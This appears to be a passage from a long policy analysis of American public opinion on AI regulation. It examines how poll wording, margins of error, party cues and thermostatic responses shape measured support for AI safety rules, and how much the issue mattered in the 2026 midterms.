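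If YouGov had not offered "not sure" as an answer, the 27% who chose it would have had to pick a side or skip the question. Such options can make a large difference in polls on AI. In an April 2025 poll, Quinnipiac University (2025) asked whether the people and organizations leading AI development represented the respondent's interests. More than half (54%) said they did not know enough to say, while 37% said no and 5% said yes. Among those who answered yes or no, 88% said no.

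The preference for safety over innovation is less sensitive to poll design. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, described in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026), 80% favored protecting the public and 19% favored promoting innovation, leaving almost nobody undecided. *Trump and AI*, the September poll of likely voters, offered a "not sure" option, which 11% chose, but 76% still favored safety and only 12% favored innovation. The polls also differed in wording and sample, but the majority for safety evidently did not depend on the lack of a "don't know" option.

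### Questions without a cost

Respondents can call every goal important when a survey question doesn't make them choose. In the AP-NORC poll described by Ortutay and Sanders, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China. The order is informative, but the poll could not show how much innovation people would give up for control.

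A substantial minority of Americans care about the race with China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found in July that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI.

Poll results on AI depend heavily on how the question mentions China. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage its risks and advancing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten chose the careful approach. These voters may not be willing to give up the U.S. lead for safety, because the question did not say that a careful country would fall behind. They could have chosen care and still assumed that the United States would stay ahead.

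Politico's September 2026 poll stated the tradeoff explicitly, asking whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind in order to reduce the risk, and the public was split. Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that Trump's voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping the lead over China and other countries, but gives no percentages, so the size of the difference between them and everyone else is unclear.

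The split is striking because 63% of the same respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. A few months earlier, YouGov had concluded from its 22% result that most Americans did not see AI as an existential threat. The two figures are compatible because death was certain in YouGov's statement once someone builds a superintelligence, while Politico asked only about a real possibility. A legislator who saw only one figure would misjudge how worried voters are.

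In Gallup's 2025 poll, large majorities of both parties' voters wanted to keep AI safety rules even if that meant slower development. That tradeoff does not seem to divide people, but support seems to weaken when the question adds that a rival country could take the lead. Opponents of a pause are likely to raise that possibility, so polls that leave it out will overstate how much support advocates of a pause would keep.

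### Who chooses the question

Poll sponsors decide which questions to ask and which answers to publicize. Common Sense Media published both its 81% and 59% results. Its later appeal to senators to remove the moratorium, *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate*, began its account of the poll with the response to the loaded statement, which more than four in five voters had agreed with.

Sponsors who worry about overregulation do the same. America's New Majority Project, which warns that restrictions could let China become the leader in AI, found that a plurality of Americans considered Chinese leadership a greater risk than rapid development at home. Under the heading "How to use this data," it advises that the threat from China can soften support for restrictions. It also acknowledges that only a minority favors rapid development, which is more persuasive because the group would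 have preferred a different result.

### Support after hearing both sides

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tested opinion against opposing arguments in a survey of 1,202 adults between July 30 and August 7, 2025. The questionnaire took about 20 minutes. Respondents first read a briefing on AI and a description of each proposal, then rated arguments for and against it before saying whether they favored it. Experts from each side of the debate reviewed the text for accuracy and checked that the arguments were the strongest available.

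The first proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job, to pass a test run by the government or an approved third party before going into general use. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains five arguments for the proposal and five against it, in alternating order. Between 77% and 84% of respondents found each supporting argument convincing, compared with 59% to 69% for the opposing ones. The most effective opposing argument was that federal officials could build their own political bias into the tests, which 69% of respondents and 73% of Republicans found convincing.

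After reading all ten arguments, 79% favored the proposal, including 84% of Republicans, 81% of Democrats and 63% of independents. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports similar results for the other proposals and compares them with a survey from March 2024:

| Proposal | All, 2024 % | All, 2025 % | Rep., 2025 % | Dem., 2025 % |
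|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test decision-making AI before use | 81 | 79 | 84 | 81 |
| Let the government audit programs already in use | 77 | 78 | 82 | 78 |
| Make companies disclose training data to the government on request | 72 | 74 | 77 | 76 |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84 | 80 | 83 | 78 |
| Label all publicly shared deepfakes | 83 | 80 | 83 | 81 |
| Seek a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | 81 | 74 | 75 | 77 |

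Republicans favored every domestic proposal slightly more than Democrats did, but residents of the most Republican states were less favorable to testing (74%) than residents of the most Democratic states (85%). The study therefore gives no good reason to think that Republicans want testing more.

Some of the support was lukewarm. Respondents also rated the testing proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable," and 70% gave it a 6 or higher, so at least nine points of the 79% in favor came from people who found it no better than tolerable. The first supporting argument convinced 83% of respondents and the first opposing one convinced 60%, so at least 43% found both convincing. This overlap could reflect real ambivalence or a tendency to agree with whatever argument is presented.

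The study has a more serious gap for anyone interested in frontier AI. None of the five objections to testing mentions China, though the White House had recently opposed regulation because it would stop the United States from dominating AI. The Politico result suggests that this objection is the most likely to move Republicans. The proposal also concerned software for decisions about loans, hiring and medical coverage, and the text compared testing it to testing new drugs. People who want the government to check a loan program may well want it to check a frontier model too, but the study did not measure this. And because respondents gave no opinion before reading the arguments, the study measured only their final opinions, not how far the objections had moved them.

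### Varying several features of a policy at once

A conjoint experiment shows people pairs of imaginary policies and asks which they prefer. This avoids some of the wording problems that arise when a survey asks directly whether people support a goal. Each policy's features are assigned at random, so over thousands of choices, policies with a given feature and policies without it are otherwise similar on average. Researchers can then calculate how much each feature raises or lowers a policy's chance of being picked.

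Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) ran a survey experiment in seven countries in December 2025, with 2,012 respondents in the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals aimed to strengthen either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. Before each group of comparisons, respondents read a short passage on the benefits and risks of AI in that field.

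Among Americans, aiming for safety instead of innovation raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 16.8 percentage points. That average includes the pairs in which both proposals had the same aim, about 43% of the total, so it implies that Americans chose the safety proposal roughly 65% of the time when the aims differed. This is a clear majority, but well below the 80% in the Fox News poll.

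Careless answering may explain part of the shortfall. In one question, respondents were supposed to ignore the apparent subject and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok," but 43.5% of the Americans failed to do so. Across all seven countries, respondents also picked the first proposal in 56% of pairs. Such random answers weaken the measured preferences without reversing them, and the results were slightly stronger among people who passed the check. The online panel company Dynata supplied the respondents, as well as part of the Maryland sample.

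Americans cared much less about who would write the rules. Having technology firms write them instead of the government lowered a proposal's chances by only 2.8 points, and making the rules international had no measurable effect. Preferences were similarly weak in a May 2026 Fox News poll, in which 54% of voters wanted the technology industry to have a great deal of responsibility for AI and 51% wanted the federal government to. A legislator may therefore be able to satisfy a voter who strongly wants safe AI by supporting an industry-written standard.

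Lundgren and Tallberg do not break down their American results by party. Across the seven countries combined, left-wing and right-wing respondents had similar preferences, but that is only indirect evidence about Democrats and Republicans.

### What the margin of error means for a partisan gap

Even a perfectly worded poll can give a misleading partisan gap, because each party's voters make up only part of the sample and their results are therefore less certain than the overall result. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation, but the uncertainty in that 7-point gap is large.

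The poll surveyed 1,007 likely voters and reported a margin of error of 4.0 points. Pollsters normally set the margin so that chance alone would move the result by no more than that amount in 95 of 100 repeated polls. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection, the margin on a result near 50% is about 98 divided by the square root of the sample size, or 3.1 points for 1,007 people.

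Weighting accounts for the difference between the 3.1-point and 4.0-point margins of error. If too few voters without a college degree answer a poll, the pollster counts each of them more heavily, so the result depends more on a small number of people. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and the sampling method increase the variance of an estimate compared with a simple random sample. Variance is proportional to the square of the margin of error, so the design effect here is (4.0 ÷ 3.1)², or about 1.7. Dividing 1,007 by 1.7 gives an effective sample of about 600, meaning the poll was about as precise as a simple random sample of 600 people.

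The published results do not list the number of respondents in each party. If there were 350 Democrats and 350 Republicans, and the same design effect applied to both, each party's effective sample would be about 210 and its margin of error nearly 7 points. The gap between two groups is less certain than either group's own result, because chance can push one up and the other down. At 80% and 73%, the margin on the gap is about 8 points, so the true gap could be anything from 15 points with Democrats ahead to 1 point with Republicans ahead. The poll therefore doesn't establish that the parties differ. Ignoring the design effect would reduce the calculated margin on the gap to about 6 points and lead to the wrong conclusion that the poll had shown a real difference.

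Polls that publish their margins of error by party suggest that these assumptions are reasonable. In May 2026, AP-NORC (2026) surveyed 1,117 adults, with margins of 5.9 points for its 412 Republicans and 5.8 for its 486 Democrats, so a 7-point gap between the parties would have been too small to detect. In September, it surveyed 2,140 adults, which reduced the margins to 4.7 and 4.3 points, just small enough to detect a 7-point gap. A pollster needs about twice the usual sample to detect the modest partisan differences that are common on AI.

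Readers cannot always compare margins between polls, because some pollsters leave out most or all of the effect of weighting. The table shows the design effect that each published margin implies:

| Poll | Respondents | Margin for a simple random sample | Published margin | Implied design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, Sept. 2026 | 2,140 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| AP-NORC, May 2026 | 1,117 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
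| *Trump and AI*, Sept. 2026 | 1,007 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| Program for Public Consultation, 2025 | 1,202 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Tech Oversight Project, Dec. 2025 | 1,800 | 2.3 | 2 | None |

The Tech Oversight Project's poll looks the most precise for its size only because its reported margin of error seems to be the one for a simple random sample, rounded down.

The same arithmetic applies when a poll finds no gap. In AIPI's June 2026 survey, which was the same size, equal shares of Democrats and Republicans supported mandatory safety tests. Under the same assumptions, actual support could have been nearly 9 points higher in either party. But the 12-point gap on government review in that survey is probably too large to be due to chance, and chance cannot plausibly explain the 24-point gap Annenberg found.

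Margins of error also don't account for who agrees to take part. The Maryland study recruited from panels of people who had volunteered to take online surveys, and only 7.9% of those invited responded. Volunteers may differ from other Americans in ways that weighting by age, education or party cannot correct. In particular, online panels may attract people who are comfortable with technology. Annenberg found that heavy AI users were slightly less likely to want more regulation, so online polls may understate the demand for it.

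### Which findings hold up

The firmest finding on specific rules is support for testing AI before use. After reading five objections, large majorities of both parties' voters still favored testing, at least for software that makes decisions about people. Voters' preference for safety over innovation also seems solid, since it appeared in polls with and without a "not sure" option and in an experiment that measured it indirectly. The strength of that preference is less certain, and figures of 80% or more probably exaggerate it.

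Samples of about 1,000 people are too small to show that the parties' voters agree exactly or that one party is a few points more favorable. Support for slowing AI development is weaker than most polls suggest, because the public splits when the question mentions falling behind. A legislator could reasonably rely on the polls when voting for a testing requirement, but citing them in favor of a pause would be riskier.

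## How leaders' statements and policy itself change voters' opinions

Republican voters' support for AI testing could shrink quickly if they take their opinions from a president who dismisses the danger. It could also shrink if Congress passes a testing law and people feel that the government has finally acted. Political scientists have found evidence of both effects, though mostly on subjects such as taxes, welfare and defense.

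### How a message changes an opinion

*The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller, gives the best-known account of how politicians influence voters. In Zaller's account, a person first has to receive a message, which is more likely if they follow politics, and then accepts or rejects it. People tend to reject messages that conflict with their values, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. When a pollster asks for their opinion, they answer from whatever considerations come to mind, so a message they have accepted affects the answer only if they think of it.

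Attention to politics makes people more likely to hear a message and better at resisting it. Suppose a leader promotes a policy that conflicts with his listeners' values. Among people who pay little attention, perhaps 10% hear the message and 80% of those accept it, so 8% change their minds. Among the moderately attentive, 50% hear it and half of those accept it, so 25% change their minds. Among the most attentive, 90% hear it but only 20% of those accept it, so 18% change their minds. In this invented example, the moderately attentive are the most likely to change their minds.

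People have less reason to resist a cue from their own party, so its effect depends mostly on whether they hear it. Zaller found that when party leaders disagree, the most attentive Democrats and Republicans move furthest apart. If AI becomes a partisan issue, the split should appear first among people who follow politics closely.

### Do voters follow, or do they choose leaders who agree with them?

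Voters may agree with their party's leaders because they chose the party for its policies, or because they adopted the leaders' positions. In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), Gabriel Lenz tried to separate these explanations by using panel surveys, which interview the same people more than once. During the 2000 presidential race, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest some of their Social Security contributions in the stock market. Few voters switched candidates over the proposal. More often, voters who learned where Bush and Al Gore stood adopted the position of the candidate they already preferred. Lenz found a similar pattern in most of the other campaigns he studied.

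Researchers can't easily tell from panel surveys why people changed their minds, because politicians usually give reasons along with their positions. Some voters may have found Bush's or Gore's arguments convincing, while others may have simply trusted the candidate.

Donald Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements on policy, which gave researchers an unusual chance to test loyalty. *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2018) used these statements in a survey experiment. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, many people who learned that Trump supported a policy moved toward it, whether it was liberal or conservative. Those most likely to follow him were strong Republicans, people who approved of him, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics.

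The last group's response is consistent with Zaller's expectation that inattentive people miss most messages. A survey experiment delivers the message to everyone, so it measures only whether people accept it. Outside the experiment, many of the same people would never have heard what Trump thought.

In *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, Broockman and Butler (2017) tested messages that voters received in ordinary life. Eight Democratic state legislators from one Midwestern state agreed to randomize what they wrote to their constituents. The researchers first surveyed voters on issues such as the minimum wage, marijuana and school vouchers, picking the positions on which each legislator seemed to have the least public support. The legislators then sent voters letters on official letterhead about issues on which the recipient did not already agree with them. A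 week after the letters arrived, the researchers asked for the voters' opinions again in an apparently unrelated phone survey.

In the first experiment, with one legislator, voters who got a letter were about 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with its position than voters who got none. The second experiment involved seven legislators and 17 issues. Some letters gave a position with little justification, some added detailed arguments, and some took no position. The letters with little justification moved opinion by 0.04 on a scale from 0 (disagree) to 1 (agree), equivalent to 4 in every 100 voters switching from disagreeing to agreeing. Adding arguments did not help; the estimated effect was 0.02, small enough to be due to chance.

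Legislators also seemed to lose no approval when voters who had disagreed with them learned their positions, and the results rule out all but a very small drop. This is a reason to doubt that majority support for AI rules will force legislators to act. However, the experiment involved only Democrats and mostly state issues. Fewer than half of the original respondents answered the second survey, which came too soon to show whether the changes in opinion lasted.

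In *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021) found larger and more durable effects in Denmark. They interviewed the same people five times in 2010 and 2011, hoping that a party would change its position between interviews. The prime minister's party and others then unexpectedly proposed to halve a widely used unemployment insurance program and, later, to abolish a popular early retirement program. The opinions of these parties' supporters moved by about 15 points compared with those of similar people whose party had not changed its position. Many went from opposing the cuts to supporting them.

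A party's reversal on welfare dominates the news for weeks, which probably explains why it changed more people's opinions than a single letter did. The reversal is also more like what would happen if a president and his party campaigned against an AI law.

### When voters don't follow

Voters need less guidance on issues they can easily place as liberal or conservative. Researchers writing on a London School of Economics blog (LSE, 2019) compared policies on taxes, preschool funding and unemployment benefits. On the more ambiguous ones, people tended to follow their party whichever side it took, while on subjects such as abortion they already knew their position. AI testing is similarly ambiguous. A conservative might see it as protection from powerful technology companies or as more federal bureaucracy, so Republican opinion on it could be easier to change than the high level of support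 suggests.

*Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* built on Barber and Pope's design and found that people were less likely to follow Trump toward a liberal position on issues that were important to them. But when he took a conservative position, Republicans who cared about the issue were more likely to follow him. Trump's criticism of AI rules fits his party's traditional dislike of regulation, so Republicans who care about AI may be more likely to adopt his view, unless they have come to see AI safety as a conservative cause.

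Self-interest also limits how far leaders can change voters' opinions. In Slothuus and Bisgaard's *Party over pocketbook*, party cues still moved people who had a large personal stake in a policy, but did not lead them to go against their own interests. A Republican who expects to lose their job to AI may be hard to convince that the technology needs no rules.

Disagreement among a party's leaders is another obstacle, because it lets voters choose whom to follow. It probably matters less when Trump is one of those leaders. Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes* describes a randomized experiment by Politico and the polling company Public First, in which his endorsement sometimes had more than twice the effect of endorsements by Republican lawmakers.

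### Experiments on AI

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have told a randomly chosen group of people that Trump or one of the parties supports an AI policy. Barber and Pope's design would suit the subject well. In September 2026 Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax," but PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged a need for some regulation. Researchers could therefore show one statement to some Republicans and the other statement to others without deceiving anyone.

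The closest substitute for a study of party leaders' statements about AI is an experiment that didn't mention parties. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a three-paragraph statement from an imaginary politician about how AI and automation would affect the economy, and others read nothing. Among those who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. A pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, a balanced one raised it by 4.0, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

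Warnings thus had more effect than reassurance, which is mildly encouraging for supporters of AI rules. The statements also brought opinions closer together, because optimists responded more to the pessimistic statement and pessimists to the optimistic one. That result may not carry over to real politics, because the politician was imaginary and had no party to which people could be loyal, and the statements were about jobs, not about losing control of powerful systems.

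In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment also lowered support for regulation.

Outside experiments, polling suggests that voters have begun to follow their parties on AI. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats had similar views of AI companies in the 2024 Axios Harris poll of corporate reputations. By 2026, Republicans had become more favorable and Democrats much less favorable. Voters may have been following party cues after a Republican president embraced the industry, or they may have formed their own reactions to what his administration did.

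### The public as a thermostat

Voters can also ask for less regulation without changing their minds about how much they want. In Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, the public's relative preference R is the difference between the level of policy it wants, P*, and the level it has, P:

R = P* − P

A positive R means the public wants more, and a negative R means it wants less. A thermostat works the same way, turning on the heat only while the room is colder than its setting.

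Suppose 100 voters each choose how strict AI rules should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and current policy is at 2. Twenty voters want 2, fifteen want 3, twenty-five want 5 and forty want 7. If a pollster asks whether there is too little regulation, 80 of them will say yes. The median voter wants 5, so R, the gap between that preference and current policy, is 5 − 2 = 3.

Congress then passes a testing law that raises P to 5. Only the forty voters who want 7 still answer "too little." Twenty-five are satisfied, and thirty-five now think there is too much regulation. R falls to zero because the median voter now has the level of regulation they wanted. The headline figure drops from 80% to 40%, although no voter's preferred level has changed. A newspaper might wrongly report that the public had turned against AI regulation.

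In the model, if the government repeals rules, P falls and more people ask for regulation. If AI becomes more frightening, P* may rise, and demand for regulation grows even though the law has not changed.

Wlezien tested the model on federal spending, using surveys that asked Americans whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount. He subtracted the share answering "too much" from the share answering "too little" to get net support for more spending. Because no survey directly measured how much defense people wanted (P*), he used dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in. From 1977 to 1991, each 1% rise in inflation-adjusted defense appropriations reduced net support for more defense spending by 2.7 points.

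People reacted far less to spending on social programs. A 1% rise in total social appropriations reduced net support by only 0.18 points, and people hardly reacted to the budgets of individual programs, apart from welfare. Wlezien attributes the difference to news coverage, which is much heavier for defense budgets, so people know when they change. His further tests suggested that the public reacted to appropriations decisions, and not separately to requests for money or to the spending that followed.

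This suggests that an AI bill would reduce demand for regulation only after it passed, and only if people noticed. The Annenberg center, whose surveys use the same kind of question as Wlezien's, found no clear change in demand between spring 2026 and that summer, after Trump's June order on voluntary model reviews. Many people had probably not heard of the order, and those who had may not have counted a voluntary review as regulation.

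Technical rules for AI developers may always be hard for the public to see. Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner argue in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* that the thermostatic model describes opinion on partisan issues, while nonpartisan issues and slow cultural changes need other models. If they are right, the model also may not describe opinion on AI well until the parties take clearer sides.

### Republican opinion before and after September 2026

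Trump dismissed the danger of AI on September 13, 2026, and in the days that followed, which can serve as a rough natural test of whether Republican voters follow him on AI. He called the backlash a Democratic hoax (Stan 2026, *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*), giving Republicans a reason to see concern about AI as the other party's opinion. If his statements moved voters as party reversals did in Denmark, Republican support for AI rules should have fallen by about 15 points.

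Measuring how Trump's remarks affected Republicans' opinions would require asking them the same question shortly before and shortly after. None of the polls described so far did this, but Navigator Research's polling allows a rough comparison. Support for more regulation was 60% overall in December 2025 and similar across the parties, so the Republican figure was presumably close to the 61% recorded among Republicans in early October 2026, three weeks after the remarks. Republican support had apparently held steady while Democratic support rose.

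Those readings are ten months apart, so Republican support could have risen by the summer and fallen back in September. Trump may also have stopped Republicans from becoming more worried along with everyone else, or pushed Democrats the other way. Navigator's figures are consistent with all of these possibilities, but they make a collapse in Republican support unlikely.

The polls on safety and innovation used different wording but point the same way. Republicans put safety first almost as often in *Trump and AI*, taken just after the remarks, as in the Fox News poll in May. Excluding respondents who were not sure, 80% chose safety in September. But each poll included only a few hundred Republicans, too few to detect an effect as small as that of the legislators' letters.

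The September poll also suggests that Trump's remarks had so little visible effect because many Republicans were unsure about his AI policy. 40% of Republicans approved of his handling of it, 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. All the Republicans polled had an opinion of his overall performance, and 77% approved. Only 42% of Republicans thought he prioritized innovation over safety, while 28% thought he prioritized safety and 30% didn't know.

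In Zaller's terms, most Republicans had not yet received the message. They might still accept it after hearing it more often, so support in mid-September is not strong evidence that they resisted the president. Democrats were much surer, with 86% disapproving of his AI policy and only 10% unsure. Some had probably heard no more about it than Republicans had and assumed they would dislike it.

Many other things changed in the same weeks, and some of them pushed Republicans in the opposite direction:

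- More than a dozen Republican lawmakers said they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026), which gave Republican voters other leaders to follow.
- Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas and a strong Trump supporter, was in a tight race for reelection. Leubsdorf (2026), in *Trump's adamant AI stance*, reports that Abbott reversed an earlier position and urged state regulators to stop issuing new permits amid the dispute over data centers.
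- The midterm campaign was under way, and ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) found the president at odds with many of his own party's candidates.
- Leaders of some frontier AI companies had publicly called for a slowdown, so voters were hearing warnings from people with a commercial reason not to give them.

Concern among the public as a whole was also rising. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found, in a survey taken September 18 to 21, that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. The parties differ much more on this than on whether safety should come before innovation. Republicans may be following Trump on how dangerous AI is while still wanting rules for it, but without earlier figures for each party, it is equally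 possible that the gap predates his remarks.

Trump's remarks also weren't a clean reversal like the Danish ones, because he had long opposed strict AI rules. Republicans who both knew and cared what he thought may have adjusted their views earlier. There was also already disagreement within the party. In May, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026), Trump's former adviser Dean Ball thought that most Republican voters rejected having no regulation, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed the president's attempt to override state laws.

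### What to expect in 2027

With Democrats running Congress and Trump still in the White House, the two theories lead to different predictions about how voters will react to events in 2027:

| Event in 2027 | If voters follow party cues | If voters behave like a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats promote an AI bill, Trump attacks it and it fails | Republican support for AI rules falls, and Democratic support holds or rises | Demand for more regulation does not fall in either party |
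| Trump backs and signs a strong testing law | Republican support for testing holds or rises | Fewer voters in both parties say there is too little regulation |
| Trump and Congress block state AI laws without adding federal rules | Republicans become more willing to do without state rules | More voters in both parties say there is too little regulation |
| Nothing passes, and Republican leaders remain divided | Republican opinion changes little | Demand holds steady, or rises if AI becomes more worrying |

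A failed Democratic bill would provide the clearest test of leaders' influence on voters, because the cues from party leaders would change while policy stayed the same. If Trump and most Republican lawmakers opposed the bill together, support among Republican voters might drop by several points within weeks, and by about 15 if the fight stayed in the news. Republicans who follow politics closely would probably change their views first. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of legislators, attributes the early bipartisan support for AI policy partly to the lack of established partisan cues. A prominent fight over a bill would help establish them.

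If a law passes, the wording of poll questions will matter even more than it does now. "Is there too little regulation?" measures how much more regulation people want than they already have (R), which should fall after any law that voters notice. "Should the government require safety tests?" is closer to measuring how much regulation they want in total (P*), which a new law need not change. If the share answering yes falls on the first question but not the second, voters are satisfied with the law. If it falls on both questions among Republicans but holds steady on the second among Democrats, Republicans are more likely to be following their party.

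## How much AI rules count when voters choose candidates

A legislator can oppose a rule that most constituents want and still win reelection if few of them choose candidates based on it. Suppose a representative who opposes AI testing expects to win by 6 percentage points in a district where 75% of voters favor testing. Some of those voters would vote against her anyway, and most of the others will stay with her because of her party or her record on taxes. If 2% of all voters switch from her to her opponent over AI, she loses 2 points and her opponent gains 2, so she wins by 2 points instead of 6.

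Supporting testing could even be the riskier choice. If an industry group responded with enough advertising to move 4% of voters to her opponent, she would lose by 2 points, even though three-quarters of the district's voters agree with her on testing.

Challengers may not be able to make AI matter more to voters just by telling them where the incumbent stands. In Broockman and Butler's experiments, legislators seemed to lose no approval when voters learned that their legislator disagreed with them.

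### Three ways to measure salience

One method is to ask people to name the country's most important problem in their own words. The answers show what is already on their minds, but they probably understate concern about AI. Someone who fears losing a job to AI may answer "the economy," and someone angry about a new data center may answer "electricity bills."

When other pollsters ask respondents to choose only one issue from a list, AI does poorly. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters in the November midterms considered the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy. That leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues combined, including health care, immigration and AI.

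AI trails the leading issues even when respondents rate each issue separately and can call many of them important. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities in Gallup's October survey. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that the economy also came first in a Pew survey. In an AP-NORC survey, the economy and living costs came well ahead of AI, according to *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026).

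Accounts of the election seem to contradict each other because choosing one issue is different from rating several. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters in its exit polls. CBS also found that they were not voters' most crucial issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took its title from the first kind of result. A voter can count data centers as a major factor while caring more about grocery prices.

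Even so, the CBS figure suggests that data centers had become much more prominent within a year. After the November 2025 elections, *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) still described them as a little-noticed influence in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia. Smith writes that AI itself was rarely the headline issue on the campaign trail in 2026.

A third method is to ask whether a candidate's position would affect the respondent's vote. This produces by far the highest numbers for AI.

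### The 71% who prefer candidates who support stricter rules

A national poll of registered voters released on September 29, 2026 found that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails (Quinnipiac University Poll, *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House*, 2026). Only 51% wanted Democrats to win the House, so at least 20% of respondents preferred pro-guardrail candidates without wanting a Democratic House. They make up at least two-fifths of the respondents who wanted a Republican House or had no opinion.

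The figure is weak evidence of how those people would vote. A question about one position leaves out everything else that voters know about a candidate, above all the party. Survey respondents can prefer a candidate who supports guardrails without giving anything up, but in an election, acting on that preference may mean voting for someone who disagrees with them about abortion or taxes. AI rules can also affect votes only if the candidates differ on them and voters know where each candidate stands.

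In the CBS exit polls, most Republicans opposed having a new data center in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates. This is rough evidence that party easily outweighs a preference about AI policy. A preference for testing AI models would probably move even fewer votes, because data centers are a more tangible issue.

A conjoint experiment like Lundgren and Tallberg's could give a better estimate if it compared imaginary candidates who differed in party and economic views as well as in their position on AI.

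### Which party voters trust on AI

Three polls in September 2026 on which party would handle AI better produced conflicting results. Axios reported on September 15 that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* described a "significant advantage" for Democrats among 1,074 likely voters. In the Quinnipiac poll, Democrats led 42% to 29%.

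Chance is unlikely to fully explain the 15-point gap between a 2-point Republican lead and Quinnipiac's 13-point Democratic lead. If each poll was about as precise as a simple random sample of 700 people, the margin of error would be 6 or 7 points on each lead and about 9 points on the difference between them.

The type of voter does not explain it well either. Rasmussen surveyed likely voters and Quinnipiac surveyed registered voters, and both found Democrats ahead.

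Wording could matter more, because many people named neither party. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when respondents volunteered it, and 13% did. Another 16% gave no opinion. If a pollster had pressed all of these people to choose, Republicans would have needed to win them by nearly three to one to draw level, which seems unlikely. But "handling" AI can mean making it safe, attracting investment or staying ahead of China, and voters may trust different parties with each. A question that mentioned China might well have helped Republicans.

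Timing may also explain the difference between the polls. Most or all of the Times/Siena interviews probably took place before news of President Trump's September 13 "hoax" remarks had spread, while Rasmussen and Quinnipiac interviewed people afterward. If so, voters must have changed their minds about AI in particular, because their general preference hardly moved. Quinnipiac had Democrats ahead by 11 points in the House race on September 10 and by 12 on September 29. Three polls from three firms can't show whether Trump's remarks caused such a change.

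Quinnipiac's questions about other issues make the Democratic lead on AI look less impressive:

| Issue | Democrats better % | Republicans better % | Democratic lead | No difference or no opinion % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 55 | 31 | 24 | 14 |
| Cost of living | 49 | 36 | 13 | 14 |
| Artificial intelligence | 42 | 29 | 13 | 29 |
| Corruption in government | 45 | 33 | 12 | 22 |
| International conflicts | 48 | 40 | 8 | 12 |
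| The economy | 48 | 42 | 6 | 10 |
| Immigration | 47 | 44 | 3 | 9 |

Democrats' lead on AI was almost the same as their lead in the race for the House. Many respondents may have named the party they already preferred. The share of voters who chose neither party was largest on AI, about three times the share on the economy. Neither party had a firm reputation on the issue, which may be why the three polls differed so much.

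### AI money and crypto money

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. News accounts of the midterms often cite $250 million in spending by crypto and AI super PACs. Most of that money came from the cryptocurrency industry, which accounted for $170 million according to White (2026) in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. The AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Sataua (2026) in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

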